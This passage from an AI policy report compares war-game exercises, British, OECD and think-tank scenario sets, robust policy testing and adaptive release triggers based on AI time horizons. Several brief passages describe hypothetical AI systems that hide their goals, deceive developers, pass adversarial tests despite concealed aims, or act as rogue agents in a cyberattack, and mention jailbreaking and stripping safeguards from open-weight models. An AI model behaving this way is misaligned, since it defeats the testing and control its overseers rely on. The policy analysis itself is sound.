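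*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a game about a race to AGI. Players learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China.

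These are the two sides of Abraham and colleagues' condition, the value of winning and the shared danger, so the sessions suggest that the model includes the right quantities. The sessions also cast doubt on the model's assumption that both countries assess those quantities in the same way, because players advising a single government did not. In the numerical example, if one country believes c is 10 and the other believes it is 30, the first will accelerate whatever the second does. The second will then accelerate too if it knows what the first believes, so convincing only one government of the danger would not be enough to prevent acceleration.

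Other scenarios concern disasters more than races. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions about a huge cyberattack that turns out to come from AI agents outside anyone's control. Before players knew this, they favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue system. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, infrastructure that could survive the attack, and a response plan written beforehand.

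*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten game sessions in which 119 players faced a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions using the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials per session played members of a cabinet.

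The exercises produce lists of disputed questions, missing capabilities and plans that need to be written. Analysts could use these lists when framing an RDM study, because players may think of an uncertainty or an option that the modellers left out. When players in ten sessions ask for early warning, that shows informed people see a need for it, but not that it would have stopped the outbreak, since the players never got to use it.

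A few dozen sessions are also too few to rank policies. Even if all six groups in one scenario had made the same choice, as many as 39 percent of similar groups might choose differently, at 95 percent confidence. To distinguish a policy that succeeds in 50 percent of sessions from one that succeeds in 70 percent, researchers would need roughly 90 sessions of each. Smith and colleagues likewise put off judging which policies are best until they have run a scenario enough times. Even hundreds of sessions, spread across nine or more scenarios, would allow few such comparisons.

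More sessions would not fix how players are selected or the lack of real consequences. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) avoids relying too heavily on the games by combining observations from five exercises with interviews and a review of earlier research.

The larger problem for studying races is that nobody in these sessions plays the rival. China's programme in Two Moonshots is scripted, so players can debate how Beijing would respond to an American speed-up but cannot find out, even within the game. In Intelligence Rising, teams do react to one another, but a facilitator decides what their actions achieve. RAND could add a second team with its own secret instructions and let it move between the two turns. Sessions would take longer, but they would test the reactions on which the prisoner's dilemma depends.

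## Written scenarios of AI's future and the policies that hold up across them

A government can use written scenarios to check a plan against several very different futures without a computer model. Experts describe each future in prose, whereas a role-playing exercise usually puts its players in a single invented crisis. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends using written scenarios alongside forecasting, arguing that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions.

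The British government, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a Brussels think tank have each published a set of scenarios for AI, and the think tank has used its set to test more than forty policies. This work rests on expert judgement. None of the three groups calculated how a policy would perform, which analysts do in robust decision making (RDM).

### How three groups built their scenarios

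The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and departments, began its AI scenarios in 2023 with five critical uncertainties, factors that are very important to AI's future and hard to foresee. They were the capability of AI systems, access to them, their safety, how widely people use them, and geopolitics. For each uncertainty, the office described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. Staff compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations whose outcomes made no sense together. That left 13, from which experts chose the five they judged most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part.

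Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set. The office split job losses from adoption, because a country can use AI widely without replacing many workers. This makes six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
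| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend. The scale is relative, so even a capability score of 1 describes systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

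Six uncertainties with five possible scores make 15,625 combinations, so the five scenarios leave out most of them. The only scenario with very capable AI also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so an official cannot use the set to see how a policy performs if progress is very fast but the systems are safe. Both scenarios with a capability score of 3 have high security, so the set gives a policy against unsafe AI a hard test only when progress is slow or extremely fast.

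The office leaves British government policy out of every scenario so that departments can add their own policies and see where they fail. It reports that departments have used the 2023 set for such tests. The 2026 document is for testing policies and doesn't list any that passed.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper from the OECD, vary only how capable AI becomes. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends, then described four trajectories:

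- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but it makes unreliable claims and needs detailed prompting and review.
- If progress slows, it handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, and people check its important decisions.
- If progress continues, it can do many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with only general direction.
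- If progress accelerates, it matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can revise its own broad goals when circumstances change.

They score each trajectory on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and give it two variants, such as "Digital Only AI" for continued progress. The scenarios vary nothing else, so officials who want to test a trade policy have to add their own geopolitical assumptions.

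The OECD set includes a future that the British one lacks, in which AI plateaus at roughly its late-2025 level. In Slow Burn, the most modest British scenario, AI already writes nearly all code. A costly investment in computing power could look sound in all five British scenarios and still lose money if progress stopped. However, Hobbs and colleagues used evidence only up to October 2025, and the best systems have improved since, so a plateau that began now would be higher than the one they describe.

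The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its AI scenarios from yes-or-no questions. Its staff listed 25 developments that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, dropping those they saw mainly as causes or effects of the others. One of the nine is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development above some threshold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. Staff checked the answers in pairs and triplets, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Outside experts then commented on the drafts.

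The results appear in Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* as five scenarios with two endings each:

- In Plateau, progress slows, and smaller and cheaper models spread widely.
- In Big AI, a few companies control capable AI agents and the market for them.
- In Arms Race, AI becomes a main front in the rivalry between the United States and China, and safety comes second.
- In Diplomacy, a serious incident or strong evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate limits.
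- In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research and progress becomes extremely fast.

Some of the combinations that the Centre discarded matter for testing policies. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, spread without large-scale misuse. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. It also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. The British Open Frontier scenario comes close to that future, with slow AI progress in a world divided into American and Chinese spheres, where export controls and conflict in East Asia limit the supply of computing power.

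The three sets are also not independent. Hobbs and Docherty gave the Centre feedback on its scenarios, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The Centre also saw the British government's use of the same method as support for its own choice. A policy that does well in all three sets has therefore passed a weaker test than it would have if the sets had been developed independently.

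### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

None of the three groups assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work. Hobbs and colleagues think the future is too uncertain for probabilities, and conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of their four trajectories. The Centre considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, publishes dates and odds.

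The forecasters' objection that choosing futures already involves judging their likelihood applies here too, since staff discarded combinations they considered implausible. An official who then counts how many scenarios a policy passes gives each remaining scenario equal weight.

Suppose that policy A is worth 1 point in Plateau and 5 points in each of the Centre's other scenarios, while policy B is worth 4 points in all of them. If the five scenarios are weighted equally, A averages 4.2 points and beats B. If an official thinks Plateau is 60 percent likely, A averages only 2.6 and B is the better choice. An official who prefers not to name a probability should still check whether the choice depends on how likely Plateau is.

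### The Centre's test of forty policies

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* (2026) appears to be the fullest published test of AI policies against written scenarios. It covers what European governments and EU institutions should do before they know which future is coming.

The Centre started with a longlist of more than forty options. Most came from its scenario work and from an earlier report its researchers co-wrote on Europe and the geopolitics of AGI. To stay on the list, an option had to help Europe in several futures, be concrete enough for a government to carry out, and fit with the other options.

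Seven of the Centre's staff then judged each option independently, scoring it from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability (how likely governments are to agree to it) and difficulty of carrying it out. They noted the scenarios in which the option would be especially valuable and any in which it could backfire. Each evaluator also gave an overall level of confidence and chose a personal top ten.

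The Centre kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious risks in a particular scenario, but a flag alone did not disqualify it.

Seven people considered at least forty options in five scenarios, which amounts to at least 1,400 judgements. The report's text does not include the votes, so readers can't tell a unanimous choice from a narrow one. Two of the seven evaluators could have thought an option would do serious damage in Takeoff without the option being flagged. Their concern would be worth reporting for a policy that could do permanent damage. The Centre acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and advises readers to treat the scores as indicative.

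It rated six of the twenty options "very urgent":

- a single European capital market, so that AI companies can raise large sums;
- AI experts in government, at close to industry pay;
- special zones where companies can build data centres quickly;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research to make AI models harder to misuse;
- research into the basic science of AI safety.

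In the report's conclusion, the Centre's list of six has simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over the semiconductor industry in place of government experts and research against misuse. The ratings for the individual options match the list above, so the conclusion may come from an earlier draft. A minister with money for only six options would need to know which list the evaluators supported.

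### Two options in five futures

The Centre's ratings for research against misuse and for technology to verify international agreements show how an option's value can change from one future to another:

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make models harder to misuse | Critical | Less urgent | Essential | Helps countries cooperate on safety | Highly valuable |
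| Verify international agreements | Less immediate demand | Moderate value | Essential | Essential | Important |

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the safeguards with carefully worded prompts. With an open-weight model, anyone can also remove the safeguards cheaply through further training. The Centre wants governments to fund ways to prevent this, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data.

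The research matters most in Plateau, where open-weight models spread widely. In Big AI, it is less urgent because restrictions already limit access to such models. In Arms Race, companies neglect safety, so public money has to make up for it. In Diplomacy, countries could use the research as a basis for cooperation. In Takeoff, it would help people manage very capable systems.

However, the Centre grants that complete protection of open-weight models may be technically impossible. In "Decentralised mayhem", one ending of its Plateau scenario, a fictional company called OmniAI hesitates to publish a powerful model because people might misuse it. It publishes the model after developing safeguards that resist further training. Within months, a research collective breaks the safeguards, and criminals use the unrestricted versions for a wave of automated hacking, by which time nobody can withdraw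 the model.

In that story, partly successful research contributes to the disaster because it gives the company the confidence to publish. "Critical" therefore describes how much people in Plateau need good safeguards, not whether government funding for the research would make that future better. An RDM analyst would treat the success of the research as a separate uncertainty and test the option in each scenario with safeguards that work, fail at once, or fail after a model is public.

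The verification option would fund ways to track where companies train models, to check a model's abilities without revealing its design, and to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. In Arms Race and Diplomacy, these tools could let rivals trust one another's promises. In Takeoff, they would provide objective records when people can no longer judge the systems directly. In Big AI, regulators could use them to enforce competition law. In Plateau, immediate demand is lower, but Europe could develop the tools while little is at stake.

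These tools have a similar problem. The Centre notes that they work only if both the United States and China accept them. In the Arms Race scenario, both countries need verification but possibly neither wants it. One ending gives some hope, because near-disasters push the great powers into an uneasy balance and neutral countries set up monitoring. In the other, the rivalry leads to war, and investment in the tools would probably achieve little.

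### Where the other options lose value

The Centre says eleven of the twenty options are less urgent or less valuable in at least one scenario. Six of them lose some importance in the Plateau scenario: the capital market, agencies that fund risky research, government experts, plans to protect tax revenue from automation, safety science, and verification. An official who expects slow progress has reason to give these six lower priority, although the Centre still considers them useful.

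Four options lose value in the Takeoff scenario: the research agencies, efforts to make European industry indispensable to AI companies, simpler regulation, and partnerships with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan. Automation may bypass the industrial partnerships, and diplomacy may be too slow to keep up, though the Centre expects agreements made beforehand to help in an emergency.

The Centre does not describe any of its twenty options as harmful in any of the five scenarios, partly because it had already removed options that did badly. But *AI Preparedness* warns in its introduction that the same measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. Readers would learn more if they could see which measures those were, but the report's text does not name the twenty or so rejected options.

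The evaluators also scored each option separately, although the Centre argues that governments should not pick and choose among the twenty. A proposed European AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre, needs the computing power from the special zones. Threats to restrict exports of chip-making technology are not credible while other countries can retaliate by cutting off energy or raw materials. The Centre rates reducing those dependencies as difficult and politically unlikely. If that effort fails, the semiconductor option loses much of its value in every scenario, which scoring options separately cannot show.

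### Other searches for policies that survive disagreement

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor look for common ground between people with different theories of AI. They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should build resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected harm. They favour measures such as more technical expertise in government, research on AI risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They expect that people who fear superintelligence can support these measures too.

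They also recommend, more cautiously, measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, such as promoting competition among AI developers through open models. They identify which measures depend on their own view of AI, so readers can see where the advice might fail. The Centre's mostly favourable ratings show this less clearly. Like their earlier criticism of extinction probabilities, their advice rests on argument rather than testing.

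Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for an American strategy that works whichever country leads in AI. They worry that governments, expecting the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, will race to build it. Their model is the Cold War, in which each superpower built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, so neither gained much by striking first. For AI, they recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

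In the race model of Abraham and colleagues, this strategy would weaken the temptation to race by raising the loser's payoff. But China might speed up if it took the new American defences for preparations to attack. The strategy also protects less against dangers from the AI systems themselves, because a country can't withstand losing control of a system it depends on. Frelinger and Mueller propose the strategy without testing it in an ensemble.

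Jackson (2026), also at RAND, makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. Jackson uses four scenarios with different levels of cost from AI risks, and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could compound into a decisive lead. In an invented example, if one country's benefits from AI grow by 3 percent a year and accidents hold another's growth to 2 percent, the first country's benefits are about 22 percent larger after twenty years. This gives people who care mainly about competition a reason to support safety measures. But the argument assumes that accidents are frequent and survivable, so it doesn't show that the same measures would prevent a single catastrophe.

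In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments into work on concrete strategies. One of their goals is a global security arrangement stable enough for rivals to build on.

The AI Futures Project instead starts with one proposal and writes a future for it. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025, proposes judging a policy by whether anyone can write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks that many AGI policies fail this test, and that writing the story reveals weak points that a policy's supporters can then fix.

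The Centre's cyber defence option shows how the method works. The Centre rates AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure as critical in Takeoff, but writing a story about it means deciding whose AI does the defending. The Centre wants Europe to control the development of its most sensitive systems but expects European models to fall short of the best American and Chinese ones, so a European system could lose to stronger attackers. Europe could use a leading foreign system instead. But in the British Take-Off scenario, the leading system has hidden goals, deceives its developers and already controls critical systems. Putting it in charge of defending the power grid would give it more control.

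The Centre foresees part of this problem. It warns that a compromised or opaque defensive system would be a valuable target and recommends constant adversarial testing, but a system that conceals its goals might pass the tests. A better version of the proposal could require human approval for the most consequential actions and keep the grid able to run without the AI.

Unlike a rating of "critical", scenario scrutiny requires people to explain each step. But the writer controls the plot, so a policy's supporter can invent a cooperative rival and an opponent a hostile one. A single story can therefore expose a missing step but cannot show how often the policy would succeed. Asking supporters and opponents to write separate stories would help.

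### Measures that recur and measures that conflict

Comparing these proposals shows which measures people with different expectations support:

| Measure | Who supports it | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | Centre for Future Generations; Narayanan and Kapoor | High pay, and hiring from companies that the government regulates |
| Research on AI safety and risks | Centre for Future Generations; Narayanan and Kapoor | Little over the aim, but some techniques may not work |
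| AI for defence | Centre for Future Generations; Narayanan and Kapoor; Frelinger and Mueller, against military threats | Gives AI more control, which is dangerous if its goals are hidden |
| Open-weight models | Narayanan and Kapoor; Centre for Future Generations, with better safeguards | Easier misuse, and possibly less control over superintelligence |
| Verification of agreements | Centre for Future Generations; Abraham and colleagues | Needs American and Chinese consent |
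| Slower AI development | Abraham and colleagues' model, if rivals can verify restraint | Frelinger and Mueller do not want to restrict the pace |

The measures with the broadest support mostly prepare people to make later decisions. Hiring experts into government is the clearest example. The Centre contrasts Britain's rapid recruitment from AI companies with a Dutch advisory council that spent three and a half years on a report about AI. The 500-page report came out three weeks before ChatGPT and didn't mention large language models. Officials who understand current systems are useful in every scenario because each one requires them to judge conflicting claims, so hiring them seems robust.

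The conflicts concern decisions the experts would eventually have to advise on, such as whether to allow open release or to slow development. A government could adopt every broadly supported measure and still be unprepared to make those decisions.

### Robust, cheap or uncontroversial

Measures might also recur because they are uncontroversial, but the Centre's ratings do not support the idea that they recur because they are easy to carry out. Of the nineteen options with published scores, it rates eight as highly difficult and only two as easy: safety science and promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Three of the six "very urgent" options are highly difficult. Unifying capital markets also has low political tractability, because governments would have to give up national rules they have defended for decades.

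There is better evidence that the selection favoured uncontroversial measures. The Centre preferred robust and tractable options to those that suit one scenario or face strong political opposition, and it warns that its list may omit important measures with prohibitive political barriers. Nearly all of the twenty measures add something, such as money, staff, infrastructure or partnerships. None would stop a company from training or releasing a model, although such a restriction is central to the Diplomacy scenario.

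Restrictions are more likely to fail a test that requires a policy to do well in every future. A strict limit on training can be very costly if AI turns out to be harmless and very valuable if it doesn't. Spending on research almost always does some good, and the evaluators did not have to weigh that good against its cost, which counted in their scores only as one part of difficulty.

As an invented example, suppose that verification technology costs 4 units and brings benefits of 20 units each in Arms Race and Diplomacy, 8 in Takeoff, 3 in Big AI and 1 in Plateau. Evaluators asked whether it is useful would answer yes in all five scenarios, but after subtracting the cost, it loses 1 unit in Big AI and 3 in Plateau.

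It could still be a good purchase, since the largest regret from buying it is 3 units and the largest regret from going without is 16. But a government would then be buying it as insurance, not because it expects a gain in every future. A limit on training that costs 30 units in Plateau and saves 200 in Takeoff is also insurance. Evaluators would probably reject it for its poor result in Plateau, even though the possible loss without it is much larger.

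A government can find out more by testing controversial measures too. Consider a British law that bars developers in the country from publishing the weights of the most capable models. The Government Office for Science did not test such a law, but its five scenarios contain enough detail to suggest what would happen:

| Scenario | Likely effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Prevents little harm, because defences generally keep up with attackers |
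| Open Frontier | Shuts British developers out of a growing market, while Chinese open models remain available to criminals |
| Augmented Growth | Adds a little protection, because defensive AI already stops most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | Might slow the spread of dangerous tools slightly, but removes possible rivals to two dominant American companies |
| Take-Off | Changes little, because major developers have already stopped publishing their models' weights |

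The law does worst in Open Frontier, where open models cause the most harm. If rated by need, it would probably be critical there, just as the Centre rated its research against misuse critical in Plateau. But Western rules have little influence over the leading Chinese systems in Open Frontier, so a law that binds only British developers would leave most of the danger in place.

An international agreement that included China would address that failure, but Open Frontier has a cooperation score of only 2. Britain could instead spend more on defences against open models that it cannot control. Both options would need testing in the same five scenarios, with costs included, before an official could say either was better than the law.

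## Signposts, triggers and lead time

The measures that hold up across written scenarios, such as hiring experts, mostly prepare a government to make decisions later. With an adaptive policy, officials make part of a later decision now by choosing how they will respond if a particular warning arrives. Planners have explored this approach for flood defences, road pricing and airports. In AI governance, one institute updates its outlook when certain events happen, and some proposals go further, but no computer study appears to have tested an adaptive rule for releasing AI models. The scores used below are invented.

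### The parts of an adaptive policy

In *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)*, Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel illustrate the method with a simplified plan for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. Schiphol loses almost half its hourly capacity in south-westerly winds, which climate change might make more common. A sixth runway would solve the problem but would waste money if the winds stayed the same. The plan is to design the runway now and build it only if crosswinds become frequent.

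A rule for releasing AI models could have the same parts. Its signpost might be the time horizon of the best AI system, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Part | Schiphol illustration | Invented release rule |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Design a sixth runway | Let developers release models after their own tests |
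| Signpost | Days a year with crosswinds | Time horizon of the best system |
| Trigger | More than 50 days, two years in a row | A set number of hours |
| Prepared response | Start building | Pause the release of more capable models |
| Person bound to act | None named | Head of the regulator, within 14 days |

The capability thresholds that AI companies set for their own models are triggers too, and some models have already reached them.

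Walker and colleagues warn that politicians may resist committing themselves in advance, but their five planning steps do not include naming the person who must act. This omission matters more for a rule on releasing AI models than for a runway, because the trigger would be reached just as a company had a valuable new model to sell, and an official who was free to reconsider would face heavy lobbying. A law could name the official, set a deadline and require the official to publish an explanation for any decision not to act.

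Planners also protect the first action against ways it could fail. KLM, for example, flies more than half of Schiphol's scheduled flights and might move many of them to Paris. The airport can hedge by attracting other airlines, and can make the move less likely by keeping a good relationship with KLM. If KLM moves flights anyway, at 25 percent moved the airport brings in more airlines, at 50 percent it adapts the terminal for passengers who begin or end their journeys in Amsterdam, and at 80 percent it reassesses the whole plan. Walker and colleagues stress that all their trigger values are illustrative.

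Reassessment is also useful when a signpost stops measuring what it should. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) suggests that a law could list the criteria that would force a review of its definitions. Its example is a rule that identifies risky models by the computing power used to train them. If better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less, the rule would miss some of the models it was written for.

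### How much a warning is worth

In the earlier invented table of release policies, the independent test had the smallest maximum regret, 25. Suppose a fourth policy relies on the developer's own tests but switches to a pause if a warning arrives. The warning can come in time, come too late or be a false alarm.

| Invented score (regret in brackets) | Slow progress, mild hazard | Fast progress, mild hazard | Slow progress, severe hazard | Fast progress, severe hazard | Largest regret |
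|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent test before release | 80 (10) | 75 (25) | 65 (5) | 25 (20) | 25 |
| Switch to a pause, timely warning | 88 (2) | 95 (5) | 65 (5) | 40 (5) | 5 |
| Switch to a pause, late warning | 88 (2) | 95 (5) | 65 (5) | 5 (40) | 40 |
| Switch to a pause, false alarm | 88 (2) | 55 (45) | 65 (5) | 40 (5) | 45 |

With timely warnings, the switch is close to the best policy in every future, losing only a few points to the cost of monitoring and to harm done before the pause begins. If the warning is late, the switch does almost as badly in the worst future as the developer's own tests, which scored 0 there. A false alarm stops useful products in a future where they were safe, and the resulting regret of 45 equals the largest regret of having no switch.

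An official who uses minimax regret and considers late warnings or false alarms possible would therefore go back to the independent test. One who compares average regret could tolerate many bad warnings. If progress is fast and the hazard is severe, the switch has lower average regret than the independent test as long as fewer than 43 percent of its warnings are late. If progress is fast but the hazard is mild, it does better as long as false alarms occur less than half the time.

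Supporters of an adaptive policy cannot assume that its warnings will work, because the warnings' reliability is also uncertain. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) proposes criteria for choosing signposts and a way to evaluate them with a model. A similar study of AI release rules would test each policy with warnings that are timely, late, false or missing.

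### How early the trigger has to be

Lead time is the time between reaching a trigger and the moment the response must be working. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) start from the point when the current plan would stop working and count back to the latest moment when officials can still decide. Their example is Dutch flood protection, where the lead time includes studying, preparing and building new defences.

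The same reasoning gives a formula for a signpost that doubles at regular intervals. Let C be the critical level, at which the response must be working, L the lead time and d the doubling time. If the signpost stands at T when officials start to act, it will stand at T × 2^(L/d) when the response is ready. That must not be higher than C, so the trigger is

T = C / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a government decides that stronger safeguards must be working by the time an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and that the safeguards take 12 months to put in place. The trigger then depends on how quickly time horizons are doubling, and estimates of that differ:

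- METR put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at about seven months, which is close to 207 days.
- The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), both put it at about four months. The institute's figure is for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time.
- METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent models' results by up to a fifth or so, so this figure may be somewhat too short.

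| Doubling time | Doublings in 12 months | Trigger for a critical level of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 1.8 | about 12 hours |
| 4 months | 3 | 5 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1 | about 2.3 hours |

If the government sets the trigger at 12 hours and the true doubling time is 89 days, AI's time horizon reaches 40 hours about five months later, leaving people unprotected for the seven months until the safeguards are ready. By then, the time horizon is about 200 hours. If the government sets the trigger at 2.3 hours and the true doubling time is 207 days, the safeguards are ready about 16 months early, and people have to maintain them or endure restrictions during that time before anyone needs them.

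In May 2026 METR put one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which is above all three triggers, so with these assumptions the warning point has already passed. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a regulator could not use them to tell when a system reached 40 hours. Anyone who chooses this signpost would have to pay for longer tests before setting a critical level that high.

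Shortening the lead time lets the government wait for better evidence. With a doubling time of four months, cutting the lead time from 12 months to six raises the trigger from 5 hours to about 14. This is the reason for designing Schiphol's runway early. A regulator could similarly draft the legal order for a pause, hire testers and agree procedures with companies before any warning arrives.

Governments often have much longer lead times. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German study of how Europe should prepare, large public IT purchases often take 12 to 24 months, and data centres take two to four years from decision to operation. With a 24-month lead time and a four-month doubling time, the trigger for a 40-hour critical level would be less than 40 minutes. Reaching a trigger this early would give little evidence of which future is arriving, so a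 government that considers the response necessary should start it now, as part of the first action.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the best measured time horizon jumps when a company releases a new model. Suppose the trigger is 5 hours, the best system is at 4 hours and the next one is at 12 hours. With a four-month doubling time, systems would reach 40 hours only about seven months after the trigger is crossed, but the response takes 12 months. A regulator can allow for this by testing models before release or by setting the trigger lower, though a lower trigger is more likely to start a response that turns out to be unnecessary.

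### False alarms and missed warnings

How sure officials must be before acting on a warning depends on how much harm comes from acting late and from acting needlessly. In the worst future in the invented table, a late response scores 5 and a timely pause scores 40, a gain of 35. When progress is fast and the hazard mild, an unnecessary pause lowers the score from 95 to 55, a loss of 40. An official who maximises the average score should therefore pause only if the probability that the warning is true is above 40 / (40 + 35), or about 53 percent. If a late response scored −500 instead of 5, a timely pause would gain 540, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent.

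Suppose 10 of 200 futures are severe, and the signpost gives a warning in 90 percent of severe futures and 10 percent of mild ones. It would then give 9 warnings in severe futures and 19 in mild ones, so only 9 of the 28 warnings, or 32 percent, would be correct. An official using the first scale would ignore such a warning, and one using the second would act on it. When officials choose a trigger, they therefore still have to judge how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Because they make these judgments before the warning arrives, other people have time to challenge them.

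Mengesha points out that false alarms also damage later warnings by making the system less credible and increasing the pressure to relax its standards, whereas missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. A regulator that twice pauses releases unnecessarily may be unable to pause them a third time.

Combining signposts changes the balance between missing severe futures and raising false alarms. Suppose three independent signposts each catch 90 percent of severe futures and give a false alarm in 10 percent of mild ones. If the trigger requires all three, false alarms fall to 0.1 percent, but the policy catches only 73 percent of severe futures. If any one is enough, the policy catches 99.9 percent, but false alarms rise to 27 percent. Real AI benchmarks tend to rise together, so combining them would change these rates less than the calculation suggests.

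A better solution is often to split the response and start the less disruptive part first. Suppose the 12-month response is nine months of preparation followed by three months to bring a pause into force. With a four-month doubling time and a critical level of 40 hours, preparation starts at 5 hours and the pause process at about 24. A false alarm at 5 hours then wastes some staff time but does not stop any products. Similarly, when signs appeared that the sea might rise faster than the Dutch flood programme's scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research before changing its building plans.

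### Signposts that are slow or secret

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that track outside conditions, such as sea level, from those that track a plan's performance through measures such as flood damage. Outside conditions usually give an earlier and clearer signal because they are closer to the cause. Performance signposts are often more convincing because they measure harm that people care about and officials are responsible for preventing.

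For an AI release rule, a model's time horizon is an outside condition, and the number of serious cyberattacks carried out with AI is a measure of performance. A minister may doubt that a 40-hour programming task matters but would find it hard to ignore a series of attacks on hospitals. However, a policy that waits for attacks responds only after people have been hurt, and some disasters might happen without smaller ones first. A regulator could use capability test results to decide when to start preparing and looking for attacks, then use either signpost to justify stronger action.

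Haasnoot and colleagues also judge signposts by whether people can measure them, whether they give reliable and timely signals, whether they convince decision-makers, and how well they connect to the institutions that must act. AI signposts are often late because the developer knows about a new capability first. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a regulator that tests only released models receives every warning four months late. With a four-month doubling time, the regulator would have to halve its trigger to compensate, from 5 hours to 2.5 in the earlier example. This adjustment does not account for companies that deliberately hold down test results.

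A legal duty to report internal test results would remove most of this delay. Rival governments are less likely to share their test results, so a signpost based on a foreign military programme might become visible only when the response was already due. Some preparations for that case would have to begin without a trigger, and many might never be used.

### A living outlook and its triggers

The online edition of the appliedAI Institute's study of European preparations, *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), contains one of the more detailed published sets of AI signposts. It gives probabilities for three speeds of AI progress over 36 months, with 5 percent for a plateau, 50 percent for continued progress and 45 percent for acceleration. Staff look for trigger events every month, review benchmarks and probabilities every quarter, and revise the whole document once a year. After a trigger event,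 they review the evidence within two weeks and publish an explanation if any probability changes by more than five percentage points.

One trigger is AI scoring above 90 percent at the same time on three benchmarks: SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software; OSWorld, which tests computer use; and GAIA, which tests general assistance. This would make acceleration more likely. The outlook puts the top GAIA score at about 75 percent, rising by three or four points a quarter, so meeting the condition could take more than a year even if the other two scores passed 90 percent much sooner. Requiring all three guards against a misleading jump on one test, but it delays the warning until the last benchmark passes 90 percent.

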